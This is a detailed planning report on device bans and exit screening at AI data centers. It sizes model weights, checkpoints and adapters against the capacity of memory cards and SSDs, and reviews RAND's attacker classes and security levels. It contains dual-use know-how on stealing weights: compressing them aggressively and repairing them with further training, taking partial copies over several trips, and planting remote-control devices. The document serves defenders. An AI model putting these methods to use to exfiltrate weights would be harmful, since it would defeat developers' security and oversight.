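# Device Bans and Exit Searches at AI Compute Sites: Protecting Terabyte Model Weights and Small Secrets

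## What can be stolen from an AI compute site, and what people carry

An AI compute site is a data center where a company trains or runs large AI models, plus the offices where staff direct that work. People carry phones, drives, tools, notebooks and spare parts in and out, and some of these could be used to take valuable information from the building. Site operators have two physical safeguards against this. A device ban keeps phones, cameras, wearables or storage media out of a given room. Exit screening searches people and bags on the way out for hardware, media, printouts or photographs.

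Bans on phones and bans on memory cards protect different things. A memory card carries away only what a computer has written onto it, so banning cards matters where a person could connect one to a machine that holds something worth copying. A phone can store files too, but it also has a camera and a microphone, and it can photograph a screen without connecting to the computer. A phone can therefore be a threat even in a room where nobody could copy a file. To choose between the rules, a planner has to know what information the room contains, how large it is in bytes, and how it could get onto a device that someone carries.

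### The assets, from 32 bytes to several terabytes

The largest assets are the models. Model weights are the numbers, called parameters, that a model learns in training and that make up the working system. RAND (2024), a US research organization, focused its report *Securing AI Model Weights* on them because a thief who has the weights needs only enough computing power and the model's architecture, the structure the numbers fit into, to use the model without restriction. The thief may even be able to infer the architecture from the weights. A checkpoint, which is a copy of a model saved during training, is often larger than the weights alone because it includes extra data needed to resume the run.

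Everything else on the list is far smaller. Source code runs the training and the finished model. A configuration file holds the settings for a particular run. Encryption keys unlock stored or transmitted data. An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build or run. These insights vary widely in size. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's companion to its report on weights, gives two extremes, a tuning trick that fits in a few sentences of conversation and a custom training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code.

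The ladder below gives orders of magnitude. The figure for code assumes about 40 characters a line.

| Asset | Rough size | What that amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| 256-bit encryption key | 32 bytes | 64 characters on a slip of paper |
| Insight that fits in a few sentences | Hundreds of bytes | Half a minute of talk |
| Configuration of a training run | Kilobytes | A page or two, or a couple of screens |
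| Code of a custom training pipeline | One or two megabytes | Hundreds of printed pages |
| Weights of a large model | Hundreds of gigabytes to terabytes | Only a storage device can hold them |
| Full training checkpoint | Several terabytes or more | One very large drive, or several drives |

A four-terabyte checkpoint is more than a hundred billion times the size of the key that might encrypt it. The weights of a large model are also around a hundred thousand times bigger than the pipeline code, though small experimental models and training data can fall in the gap between them. A person could photograph, write down or remember the secrets below this gap, but couldn't memorize a whole codebase. Taking anything above it requires storage hardware or a network connection.

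RAND assumes that the weights of frontier models, the most capable of their time, reach terabytes, and argues that this size makes unauthorized copying easier to monitor or prevent. The same report describes the architecture as much easier to steal, since it can leave over a network or in an engineer's mind, and many more people need to know it. Insights are vulnerable in the same ways. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend, so a planner can't assume that the important secrets will be bulky.

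The size of a key doesn't indicate its value, because a key is worth whatever it unlocks. A stolen drive of encrypted weights is useless by itself, and a key written on a slip of paper usually is too, but a thief who has both can decrypt the model.

### Four rooms

The compute hall holds the servers and the AI accelerators, the specialized chips that do the calculation. The weights are also here, and they may be unencrypted in the accelerators' memory during computation. But a person walking through with a camera could record little beyond the equipment and perhaps a maintenance console. Photographing the weights off a screen is impractical because one terabyte would take 200 million screenfuls, at 5,000 characters per screenful and one character per byte.

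A storage area next to the hall usually holds replacement drives, drives going out for repair and failed drives awaiting destruction. Each may hold a whole model, part of one or nothing. Whether a thief could use the contents depends on encryption at rest, which keeps stored data scrambled. People may also have legitimate reasons to carry a drive full of weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the most heavily protected AI sites, calls for a physical limit on how fast data can leave the areas that hold the weights. Any larger transfer between these areas has to travel on encrypted physical media. At a site built this way, a guard can't treat every drive someone carries as contraband.

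Staff at the operations desk monitor and manage the machines from screens that show configurations, network layouts, alarms and sometimes credentials. Nearly all of these are small enough to capture in one photograph. An operator with enough authority may also be able to copy large files stored elsewhere.

The research office has the code, the experimental results, the whiteboards and the conversations. Whether it also has weights depends on the site. In the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, every system with direct access to the protected models operates inside a "Weight Enclave" within a single facility, and nobody may use an interactive coding environment there. Researchers work on a wider network that can extend to remote offices, such as one in San Francisco, but has no direct access to the weights. Practice has been looser. Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a talk on data centers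 and model weights, that developers' laptops sometimes still held weights, so an ordinary office may contain them too.

This map of rooms works better for weights than for insights. RAND could analyze weight security environment by environment (training, research, internal use, public service, and installation at another organization) because weights are files in known places. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues gave up that approach for insights. A training recipe may exist at once in code, in an internal document and in the memory of its developers, who also work at home and talk at conferences. Even if a site removes all weights from an office, the researchers who work there still know the insights.

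### Three ways a carried object takes part in a theft

Most people picture data theft as someone bringing in an empty device, copying data to it and taking it out again. The device could be a memory card, USB drive or portable solid-state drive (together called removable media), or a phone used as a disk. It needs enough capacity, a working connection to a machine that can read the data in usable form, and enough time for the copy to finish. If any of these is missing, the person leaves with no data or a useless fragment.

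The thief may instead take hardware that was already inside, such as a server drive, a spare part or a laptop. The site's own systems have already written the data to it, so the thief doesn't need to copy anything, and the capacity of pocket devices and the speed of ports don't matter. A ban on bringing devices in doesn't prevent this. The outcome depends on whether anyone notices the hardware leaving or missing, and whether the thief can decrypt it.

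People can also record what they see or hear with a phone camera, smart glasses, a voice recorder or a notebook, or they can memorize it. Locked ports and encrypted drives don't prevent this once the information is readable on a screen or audible. The amount of information captured this way is tiny compared with model weights, but it is enough for a compact secret.

RAND's two lists of attack vectors, meaning techniques that bring a thief closer to the asset, reflect the difference between weights and insights. The 2024 report on weights lists 38. The list by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues has 44, including six new ones specific to insights. Five of those six involve watching, listening, or getting at what people remember: surveillance from outside, surveillance from inside, shoulder surfing, elicitation in conversation, and former employees. Visual or audio surveillance alone can be enough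 to steal an insight, whereas for weights it mattered only as a step in a longer operation.

A visitor can also bring in a device and leave it there, so that the data later goes out by network or radio and an exit search finds nothing. RAND mentions a commercially sold $180 USB cable that can give full remote control of a computer. Only entrance controls or a sweep of the room would catch such a device.

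Phones and memory cards can both store data, but a phone can also take photos, so a phone ban and a card ban overlap without being equivalent.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

How much of this a site needs to worry about depends on the attacker. RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines five matching security levels. Each level is the protection a system needs against the class with the same number.

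| Class | Size of the operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; also insiders | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
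| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups and many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years, up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The wording is more tentative at higher levels. A level 3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while a level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them.

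Insiders fit awkwardly in the third class (OC3). An employee acting alone has much less money and technical skill than a ten-person criminal team, but may have legitimate access to what is worth stealing. RAND groups the two because defending against either takes a similar investment, though the measures only partly overlap. Each class also has the capabilities of those below it, so an intelligence service in OC4 can do whatever an OC3 attacker can, and may bribe an employee or get someone hired.

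RAND's threat model includes insiders only from level 3 up, which makes the boundary between levels 2 and 3 the important one for device bans. Someone who could pocket a card in a compute hall usually has permission to be there. RAND leaves insiders out of the level 2 threat model even though it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

The levels rest on expert judgment, drawn from interviews with 32 people for the weights report and from a workshop and follow-up engagements with 20 people for the insights report. RAND offers them as benchmarks and says they are not a complete standard. The experts agreed least about physical security. Their estimates varied little for ordinary digital attacks but a lot for physical access and human intelligence. In the later study, some participants from conventional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical measures were worth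 the cost, but most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential against states.

### Separate levels for weights and insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five attacker classes but split the levels into two sets. WSL1 to WSL5 are the original levels for weights, and ISL1 to ISL5 are new levels for algorithmic insights. The insight levels build on the weight levels, so ISL1, for instance, includes all the WSL1 measures by default and adds some of its own. Part of the reason is that stolen weights can reveal some of the innovations used to make them.

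An organization may still aim at different security levels for its weights and its secrets. The RAND team gives the example of a company at WSL4 and ISL2 that judges its weights to be the more likely target. Such a company could consistently forbid phones near the machines that store the weights while letting researchers keep theirs at their desks. The opposite combination makes less sense because the scale is cumulative, so a company that fully meets ISL4 has already adopted the WSL4 measures. Thiergart and colleagues make a similar distinction in their draft, where the construction rules for a building depend on whether the operator fears only the theft of weights and keys, or also sabotage, autonomous action by the AI and the theft of algorithms.

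### Where the leading laboratories stand

Public estimates put the leading companies' protection of model weights at around level 3, and those estimates have changed little. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads the task force behind the SL5 draft, guessed that most frontier laboratories were just moving from level 2 to level 3, with some well below that. By mid-2026 the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* rated the leading companies as broadly equivalent to level 3, with a few measures closer to level 4.

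The newest rating dates from December 4, 2026, when the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, which is a fair reason not to rely on the difference between "at" and "just below". But the company's own risk report of August 2026 supports the rating. According to Faisal, it described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using chains of previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for Anthropic's current safeguards. All of this concerns weights, and the reported rating does not cover insights, which have their own scale.

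## How many bytes a model's weights occupy

The size of a weight file depends on how many parameters the model has and how many bits the file uses for each one. A byte is eight bits, so:

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

One trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes (TB) at 16 bits each, 1 TB at 8 bits and 0.5 TB at 4 bits. Developers have traditionally stored models at 16 bits. Storing each parameter in fewer bits, known as quantization, shrinks the file but lowers the model's quality somewhat. It also makes the model cheaper to run, so a company often has reason to keep an 8-bit or 4-bit copy, and a thief may not need to make one.

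### Published file sizes

Readers can check the formula against open-weight models, which anyone can download. vLLM's *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B*, a guide to running a 2.4-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, lists file sizes at several precisions. Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) gives a size of 1.56 TB for Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that another Chinese company, Moonshot, released in July 2026. The table converts the vLLM guide's figures from tebibytes to terabytes, since a tebibyte is about 10 percent larger.

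| Model and format | Size by the formula | Published size |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8, 16 bits | 4.8 TB | 4.89 TB |
| Qwen3.8, 8 bits | 2.4 TB | 2.50 TB |
| Qwen3.8, 4 bits (NVFP4, for NVIDIA chips) | 1.2 TB | 1.45 TB |
| Qwen3.8, 4 bits (MXFP4, for AMD chips) | 1.2 TB | 1.59 TB |
| Kimi K3, 4 bits (MXFP4) | 1.4 TB | 1.56 TB |

The formula is accurate to about 4 percent at 16 and 8 bits, but the 4-bit files are 11 to 33 percent larger than it predicts, because each small group of weights needs a shared scaling factor and developers leave some parts of the model at higher precision. NVIDIA (2026) converted only some of the model's operations in its published 4-bit version of Qwen3.8, and estimates that the file shrank by a factor of about 2.5, not 4. For planning, 0.6 bytes per parameter is a better guess for a 4-bit file than 0.5.

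According to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* model card, Moonshot prepared the model's weights for 4-bit storage during the later stages of training. The 1.56 TB file is therefore the full-quality release, and there is no larger public original.

Several other large open models of 2026 are smaller. Mistral Large 4 has one trillion parameters, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in October in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Meituan's LongCat-2.0 have 1.6 trillion each, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro is the same size as K3, according to an AI-written blog post, Hermes (2026), *2.8 Trillion Parameters And No Partnership Label*. In a summary of Hugging Face data by baeke.info (2026), the largest Chinese open model in each month of the year has between 754 billion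 and 2.78 trillion parameters, or roughly 0.5 to 1.7 TB at 4 bits.

### Estimates for closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose how many parameters their leading models have. Outsiders can estimate the number from a model's speed and price, since a bigger model costs more to run. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* gives a guess of about 400 billion parameters for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Such estimates can be off by a factor of two or more because outsiders don't know the company's hardware, its profit margin or how heavily it has quantized the model.

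*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts it knows. A model can't work out the founding year of an obscure museum, so it has to store the year, and a model with more parameters can store more such facts. Li asked models 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity, fitted a line relating score to size on open models, and used it to estimate the sizes of closed ones. Thompson records that the first version of the paper estimated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90 percent range of 3.2 to 28.7 trillion.

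Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis for a forum post and got about 1.5 trillion. They found that Li's code had rounded negative scores up to zero, which raised small models' scores. This made the line too shallow, so a high-scoring closed model appeared far larger than it should have. They also flagged about 9 percent of the questions as ambiguous or wrong. They don't trust their own estimate either, and think the sixfold drop shows that the method is too sensitive to give a reliable number.

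Li has since changed the scoring so that the rounding no longer occurs, and now reports ranges that extend about a factor of three above and below each estimate. Several closed models are still plausibly larger than any open model of the time, the largest of which in Li's sample had 1.6 trillion parameters. These models all date from spring 2026 or earlier and have since been replaced. A planner without inside information could reasonably assume 3 trillion parameters, about the size of Kimi K3, and test the plan against 1 trillion and 10 trillion. These figures are guesses, and a company planning for its own site should use the real number, which it knows.

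### Why a thief needs all of a mixture-of-experts model

Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 are mixture-of-experts models. Most layers of such a model contain many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Kimi K3's router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token, and the model also uses two shared experts, so it uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters on a given token.

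At 4 bits, those 104 billion parameters would occupy about 60 GB. A thief could not steal a fixed 60 GB subset of the weights and use it as a smaller Kimi K3, because the router chooses experts again for each token and different text uses different experts.

Li's results support the same conclusion. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67 percent of the variation in factual knowledge, and active parameters explained 41 percent. Benjamin and Lawrence think the gap is partly a statistical artifact, because active parameter counts vary little in the sample. They still found that a mixture-of-experts model with 600 billion total parameters behaves like an ordinary model with 600 billion.

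Some experts may be dispensable, though. The vLLM guide lists a version of Qwen3.8 from which Red Hat has removed some experts, and at 4 bits it is about a fifth smaller than the complete model. The guide gives no quality figures for this version. Even if its quality holds up, a fifth is a modest saving compared with that from quantization.

### Why a training checkpoint is larger

Most of the extra data in a checkpoint belongs to the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. The classic accounting comes from Microsoft's ZeRO paper of 2019, which counted the memory that training needed for each parameter with Adam, then the standard optimizer:

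- 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight used in calculation
- 2 bytes for the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the next adjustment
- 4 bytes for a more precise 32-bit master copy of the weight
- 4 bytes for a running average of recent gradients
- 4 bytes for a running average of their squares

That makes 16 bytes per parameter. A checkpoint can omit the gradient because training recomputes it at every step, leaving 14 bytes. It can also omit the 16-bit weight, which software can rebuild from the master copy, leaving 12. By this count, a one-trillion-parameter model has 2 TB of weights and a checkpoint of 12 to 14 TB.

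Developers have since reduced the optimizer data. DeepSeek kept both running averages in 16 bits when it trained its V3 model in 2024, which brings the total to 8 bytes per parameter if the extra 16-bit copy of the weight is left out. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, the predecessor of K3, with Muon, an optimizer that needs only one running average for most parameters. Companies rarely publish the layout of their checkpoints, so 8 to 14 bytes per parameter is a sensible range.

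Planners shouldn't count on a checkpoint's extra size for protection, because a thief who only wants to run the model doesn't need the optimizer data and can leave it behind if able to process the checkpoint before copying it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) calls a checkpoint "a portable copy of the model" and finds that existing security standards don't sufficiently cover checkpoint systems. It recommends strong access and integrity controls wherever checkpoints are stored.

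### The smallest copy worth stealing

A large model performs almost as well at 4 bits as at 16. NVIDIA ran Qwen3.8 at both precisions on six tests of science, coding, instruction-following and long documents. The scores differed by less than two points on every test, and the 4-bit version scored slightly higher on five, which suggests the differences are mostly noise. NVIDIA has an interest in this result because it sells chips designed for its 4-bit format, but Moonshot's decision to release its best model only at 4 bits supports the finding. A thief therefore gives up very little by taking the 4-bit copy. A one-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits occupies only about 0.6 TB, so RAND's assumption that frontier weights reach terabytes does not always hold.

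Developers also publish smaller versions of models. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit* would occupy about 0.9 TB by the formula, though its publication isn't evidence that it works well.

A thief can accept more damage from compression than a company would, because the company needs a model that works right away, while the thief could repair a damaged copy with further training. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. They compressed the weights of two small models from Alibaba's Qwen2 family, trained the damaged models further, and measured them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25 percent.

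| Model | Bits per parameter | MMLU score after repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 16 (original) | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 |
| 7 billion parameters | 16 (original) | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 48.5 |

The smaller model kept nearly all of its score at about a fourteenth of its original size. Repairing it took one billion tokens of text, around 0.01 percent of what Alibaba had used to train the original. When the researchers gave the same extra training to a model with random weights, it still scored no better than chance, so the ability came from the compressed copy.

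The larger model did much worse, but it also got only a twentieth as much repair training, so the experiment doesn't show whether larger models are harder to compress or just need more repair. At about 3 bits, a standard quantization method did as well as the one designed for theft.

Brown and colleagues claim that thieves could compress weights 16 to 100 times with minimal trade-offs, but the evidence for the upper end is weaker. They compressed Meta's Llama 3 70B to 0.1 bits per parameter and found that the reconstructed weights stayed close to the originals. They didn't run their full tests on that model, and close weights don't reliably show that a model still works. Whether it does matters a great deal for pocket devices, because Kimi K3 would take up 400 GB at 1.15 bits per parameter but only 35 GB at 0.1.

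There is also reason to doubt that 0.1 bits per parameter could preserve everything. Li cites experiments in which language models stored roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A file can't hold more information than its size allows, so if a frontier model stores close to that much, a copy at 0.1 bits could keep at most a twentieth of its facts. Real models may store less than the experimental ones, and reasoning skills may compress better than facts. A thief might end up with a model that reasons fairly well but has lost most obscure facts, and a multiple-choice exam wouldn't reveal much of that loss.

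The compression ratios are also relative to 16 bits per parameter. Kimi K3 already occupies 4.5 bits per parameter, so compressing it to 1.15 bits would shrink it only by a factor of four. No published test covers a model of a trillion parameters or more at such low precision, so planners can reasonably use about 1 bit per parameter as a stress case, but it is a poor central estimate.

Defenders can't do much to stop a thief from compressing the weights. Brown and colleagues trained a small model to resist compression, but this made it only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress. They prefer watermarking, which hides a signature in the weights that can show where and when a stolen copy was made, but a watermark doesn't make the copy any larger.

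### Distilled models and adapters

A distilled model is a smaller model that a company trains on the outputs of a larger one. It runs without the larger model, and the same formula gives its size. One with 30 billion parameters takes up about 18 GB at 4 bits. It won't match the larger model, especially on obscure facts, but small models have become much better at reasoning. Li found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, rose by about two points a month among open models of a given size. A site should list its distilled models as separate assets, because a control that relies on the flagship model's size won't protect them.

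A fine-tuning adapter is even smaller. It stores changes to an existing model's weights, usually as pairs of thin matrices instead of full ones. Replacing a full 7,168 × 7,168 weight matrix, which matches the width of Kimi K3's layers, takes about 51 million numbers. A rank-16 adapter, whose thin matrices are each 16 numbers wide, needs 2 × 7,168 × 16, or about 230,000 numbers, less than half a percent of the full matrix. Whole adapters typically range from megabytes to a few gigabytes.

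An adapter only works with its base model, so stealing an adapter for a secret base gains a thief little unless they can also get the base. If the base is an open-weight model, however, the thief can download it, and the adapter contains everything the company added.

### Partial copies

Brown and colleagues assume, without measuring it, that part of a model is worth far less than all of it. The assumption is reasonable because each layer works on the output of the previous one, so a model missing a stretch of layers produces nonsense unless someone retrains it. A copy of the Kimi K3 repository on Hugging Face has 96 weight files. Most are about 17 GB, roughly the size of one of the model's 93 layers, so a single file can't be used on its own to answer questions.

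Fragments still have some value. The dimensions of even a single layer can reveal part of the architecture, and a mixture-of-experts model with a few experts missing may degrade gradually instead of failing. Most importantly, someone who takes a different tenth of the weights on each of ten occasions has the whole model, if the pieces come from the same version. So the planner's limit has to apply to the total a person could remove over the life of a model, not only to one trip.

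### Sizes for planning

The sizes for 1, 8 and 16 bits come from the formula. Those for 4-bit files assume 0.6 bytes per parameter, and those for checkpoints assume 8 to 14 bytes per parameter. A planner who knows the true parameter count can multiply it by the value in the second column to estimate the file size.

| What the thief takes | Bytes per parameter | Low case: 1 trillion parameters | Central case: 3 trillion | High case: 10 trillion |
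|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at about 1 bit, needing repair (stress case) | 0.125 | 0.13 TB | 0.38 TB | 1.3 TB |
| Weights at 4 bits, nearly full quality | 0.6 | 0.6 TB | 1.8 TB | 6 TB |
| Weights at 8 bits | 1 | 1 TB | 3 TB | 10 TB |
| Weights at 16 bits | 2 | 2 TB | 6 TB | 20 TB |
| Checkpoint with trimmed optimizer data | 8 | 8 TB | 24 TB | 80 TB |
| Checkpoint with classic optimizer data | 14 | 14 TB | 42 TB | 140 TB |

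## How much data a pocket-sized device can hold

A three-trillion-parameter model takes up about 1.8 TB at 4 bits per parameter. The largest microSD cards sold in ordinary shops hold 2 TB, so the model would fit on a card about the size of a fingernail.

### Capacity, size, speed and price

Sandisk's data sheet for its 2 TB Extreme microSD card gives the dimensions as 14.99 × 10.92 × 1.02 mm and the weight as 0.26 grams. After rounding, the density works out as follows:

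15 × 11 × 1 mm = 165 mm³ = 0.165 cm³

2 TB ÷ 0.165 cm³ ≈ 12 TB per cm³

The table compares this card with larger devices. An M.2 SSD is a bare circuit board that plugs into a slot inside a laptop or server, and a portable SSD has a case and a USB port. The examples are Lexar's NM1090 PRO (M.2 SSD), Samsung's T5 EVO (portable SSD), Apple's iPhone 17 Pro Max (phone) and Kioxia's LC9 (data-center SSD, announced in 2025). The LC9 is among the largest SSDs any company has announced. Speeds are the manufacturers' stated maximums.

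| Device | Capacity | Outer dimensions | TB per cm³ | Rated write speed | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| microSD card | 2 TB | 15 × 11 × 1 mm | 12 | 150 MB/s | $290 to $570 |
| Full-size SD card | 2 TB | 32 × 24 × 2.1 mm | 1.2 | 150 MB/s | $550 |
| M.2 SSD | 8 TB | 80 × 22 × about 4 mm | 1.1 | 13,400 MB/s | Probably $2,000 or more |
| Portable SSD | 8 TB | 95 × 40 × 17 mm | 0.12 | 460 MB/s | $650 at its 2023 launch |
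| Phone | 2 TB | 163 × 78 × 8.8 mm | 0.02 | None published; the port carries up to 1,250 MB/s | $1,999 |
| Data-center SSD | 245.76 TB | 100 × 70 × 15 mm | 2.3 | 3,000 MB/s | No list price |

The microSD card is about five times as dense as the data-center drive, ten times as dense as the M.2 drive and a hundred times as dense as the portable SSD. Much of the difference is due to packaging, because a memory card is little more than a stack of memory chips and a controller in plastic, while an SSD also has a circuit board, a connector and often a metal case. A phone has the lowest density because most of it is battery, screen and cameras.

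Density determines how little space a given amount of data takes up, but the capacity of each device also matters, because someone filling many small cards has to swap them. The data-center drive holds as much as 123 of the microSD cards. It is shorter than a large phone, though nearly twice as thick.

These devices can run slower than their rated speeds. The 2 TB cards use the UHS-I interface, whose standard maximum is 104 MB/s, and reach 150 MB/s only in a reader that supports the maker's faster mode. Cameraland's *SanDisk 2TB Extreme PRO UHS-I SDXC Memory Card (250MB/s)*, a shop listing for the full-size card, gives a guaranteed minimum of only 30 MB/s. Lexar's rated speed for the M.2 drive likewise requires a fast internal slot, and the drive would write much more slowly through a USB adapter.

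Faster cards are available at higher prices. In April 2026, Sandisk introduced a 2 TB SD card that writes at up to 305 MB/s (Gunning, 2026, *Sandisk Shows New CFexpress 4.0 Type B Card*). RedShark News gave its price as $1,999. Sandisk (2026) also offers a 4 TB card in CFexpress Type B, a larger format for professional video cameras. It measures roughly 39 × 30 × 4 mm and needs its own kind of reader. Sandisk rates it at 3,500 MB/s, so it can accept data at the speed of a good internal SSD.

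A microSD card can be fast despite its size if it uses the microSD Express format, as cards for Nintendo's Switch 2 game console do. Sandisk's 1 TB Express card writes at up to 800 MB/s, Notebookcheck (2026) reported in August. By the end of November, shops were discounting Express cards of up to 2 TB (Bendle, 2026, *Best Cyber Monday Nintendo Switch 2 microSD Express card deals 2026*).

RedShark News reported in April 2026 that wholesale flash memory prices had more than tripled since September 2025, mostly because AI data centers were buying so much of it. In June, Sandisk was asking $569.99 for its 2 TB Extreme Pro microSD card and $549.99 for the full-size version, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 8TB SD cards are set to ship 'shortly'*. *Enjoy exceptional value on this 2TB Team Group Pro+ microSD card* (Jennings, 2026) reported that a 2 TB microSD card from Team Group cost $289.99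 in the November sales. TechRadar's *Sandisk's new NAS SSDs bring 7.68TB capacities and 14 PBW endurance* put a 7.68 TB SSD at over $2,000 in August, and the M.2 price in the table is based on that figure.

None of these prices would stop a thief. RAND gives its weakest class of attacker a budget of up to $1,000, enough to buy three of the Team Group cards, which together hold 6 TB.

### Cards above 2 TB

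In August 2024 Western Digital, then Sandisk's parent company, announced a 4 TB microSD card and an 8 TB SD card, and showed a 16 TB external SSD as a concept (PetaPixel, *SanDisk is the First to Cram 4TB into a microSD*, 2024). The retail versions of that drive hold 4 TB or 8 TB (American Cinematographer, *Western Digital Announces SanDisk Desk Drive*).

Sandisk planned to start selling the cards in 2025 but missed that date. In June 2026, a poster at Computex, a trade fair in Taipei, listed both cards. Notebookcheck's *SanDisk’s first SD cards up to 8 TB (SDUC)* reports that several companies there said the cards would arrive soon, but Sandisk declined to give a date or price. In July, Digital Camera World's *World's first 8TB SD and 4TB microSD cards are coming soon!* described samples as almost ready to ship.

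No public report appears to show either card on sale to consumers by early December 2026. However, the SD Association, the industry group that sets the standards, states in *State of Memory Technology and Trends to Watch in 2026* that cards of several terabytes are "already shipping", without naming a product or a customer. TechRadar's *'SDUC cards in multi-terabyte capacities are already shipping'* notes that such cards are hard to find in ordinary shops and suggests that the claim might refer to industrial or specialist uses.

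The SD Association also offers 4 TB sample cards to companies that make readers and other devices, according to its *How to Prepare for the Future of Memory Technology with SDUC*. So 4 TB cards exist outside Sandisk, even if ordinary buyers can't order them. A site that worries only about opportunistic thieves can plan around 2 TB cards for now, but a site that expects to be targeted by a state intelligence service should assume 4 TB.

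The new cards need new readers because of how older ones count. An SD card stores data in blocks of 512 bytes, and a device finds each block by its number. The current standard, SDXC, uses 32-bit block numbers, which sets the maximum capacity:

2³² blocks × 512 bytes ≈ 2.2 TB

The industry calls this limit 2 TB. The newer standard, SDUC (Secure Digital Ultra Capacity), adds six bits to the block number, which raises the limit 64-fold to 128 TB. The higher limit applies to both card sizes, according to SD Association material.

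A device without SDUC support can't start the card, even at reduced speed or capacity. Notebookcheck found that even brand-new SD Express readers lack this support, and Tom's Hardware reported that no device on the market accepted SDUC cards in June 2026. TechSpot expected readers that would handle SDUC and the two fast SD formats, but no later report appears to name one on sale.

Incompatibility probably won't protect a site for long. The SD Association advises owners of existing readers to look for a firmware update, which implies that some current hardware could work with new software. It also notes that Linux's open-source SD driver recently gained SDUC support.

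If the planned 4 TB microSD card reaches shops, it will hold about 24 TB per cubic centimeter. It and the planned 8 TB SD card will be slow, with a theoretical maximum of 104 MB/s and a guaranteed minimum of 10 MB/s. Tom's Hardware extrapolated from the price of 2 TB cards and guessed that the 4 TB card would cost about $1,200 and the 8 TB card about $2,200.

### How many objects a model would fill

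Dividing the model sizes from the previous section by these capacities, and rounding up, gives the number of objects a thief would need.

| What the thief takes | Size | 2 TB cards or phones | 8 TB SSDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 as published, 4 bits | 1.56 TB | 1 | 1 |
| 3 trillion parameters, 4 bits | 1.8 TB | 1 | 1 |
| 3 trillion parameters, 8 bits | 3 TB | 2 | 1 |
| 3 trillion parameters, 16 bits | 6 TB | 3 | 1 |
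| 10 trillion parameters, 4 bits | 6 TB | 3 | 1 |
| 10 trillion parameters, 16 bits | 20 TB | 10 | 3 |
| Checkpoint, 3 trillion parameters | 24 to 42 TB | 12 to 21 | 3 to 6 |
| Checkpoint, 10 trillion parameters | 80 to 140 TB | 40 to 70 | 10 to 18 |

These counts use the capacity printed on the device. Sandisk's data sheet defines a terabyte as a trillion bytes, with somewhat less space available to users, so a file equal in size to the cards' combined printed capacity would need one more card.

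The 70 microSD cards needed to hold the 140 TB checkpoint in the bottom row wouldn't be hard to carry. Together they take up less than 12 cubic centimeters, under a tablespoon, and weigh 18 grams. They would cost about $20,000 at the November sale price, and filling them one after another would be slow and conspicuous. One data-center SSD could hold the same checkpoint with room to spare.

A 2 TB phone is the most expensive version on sale, and many phones have only 128 or 256 GB. A 256 GB phone couldn't hold even the stress case for a three-trillion-parameter model, which is 0.38 TB at about 1 bit per parameter. With enough free space, it could hold the 0.13 TB stress case for a one-trillion-parameter model. A rule based on each phone's capacity would be very hard to apply, because a guard can't tell a phone's capacity by looking at it and most phones can use an external drive.

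### Whether models have outgrown memory cards

The largest microSD card in 2017 held 400 GB, while a decade earlier manufacturers had boasted of 8 GB (Fortune, 2017). The first 1 TB cards followed in 2019 (Price, 2019, *1TB microSD Cards Are Coming to a Store Near You*), and the first 2 TB card went on sale in 2024 (heise online, *The first MicroSD memory card with 2 TByte is on sale*).

| Year | Largest new microSD card | Sandisk's price | Price per TB |
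|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 400 GB | $250 | $625 |
| 2019 | 1 TB | $450 | $450 |
| 2024 | 2 TB | €320 | €160 |

Card capacity grew fiftyfold in the ten years to 2017, doubling about every 21 months. It then grew only fivefold in the seven years to 2024, doubling about every three years, and the largest card in shops has had the same capacity since. The limit in the SDXC standard explains some of the recent pause, because a larger card can't be used until there are devices that can read it.

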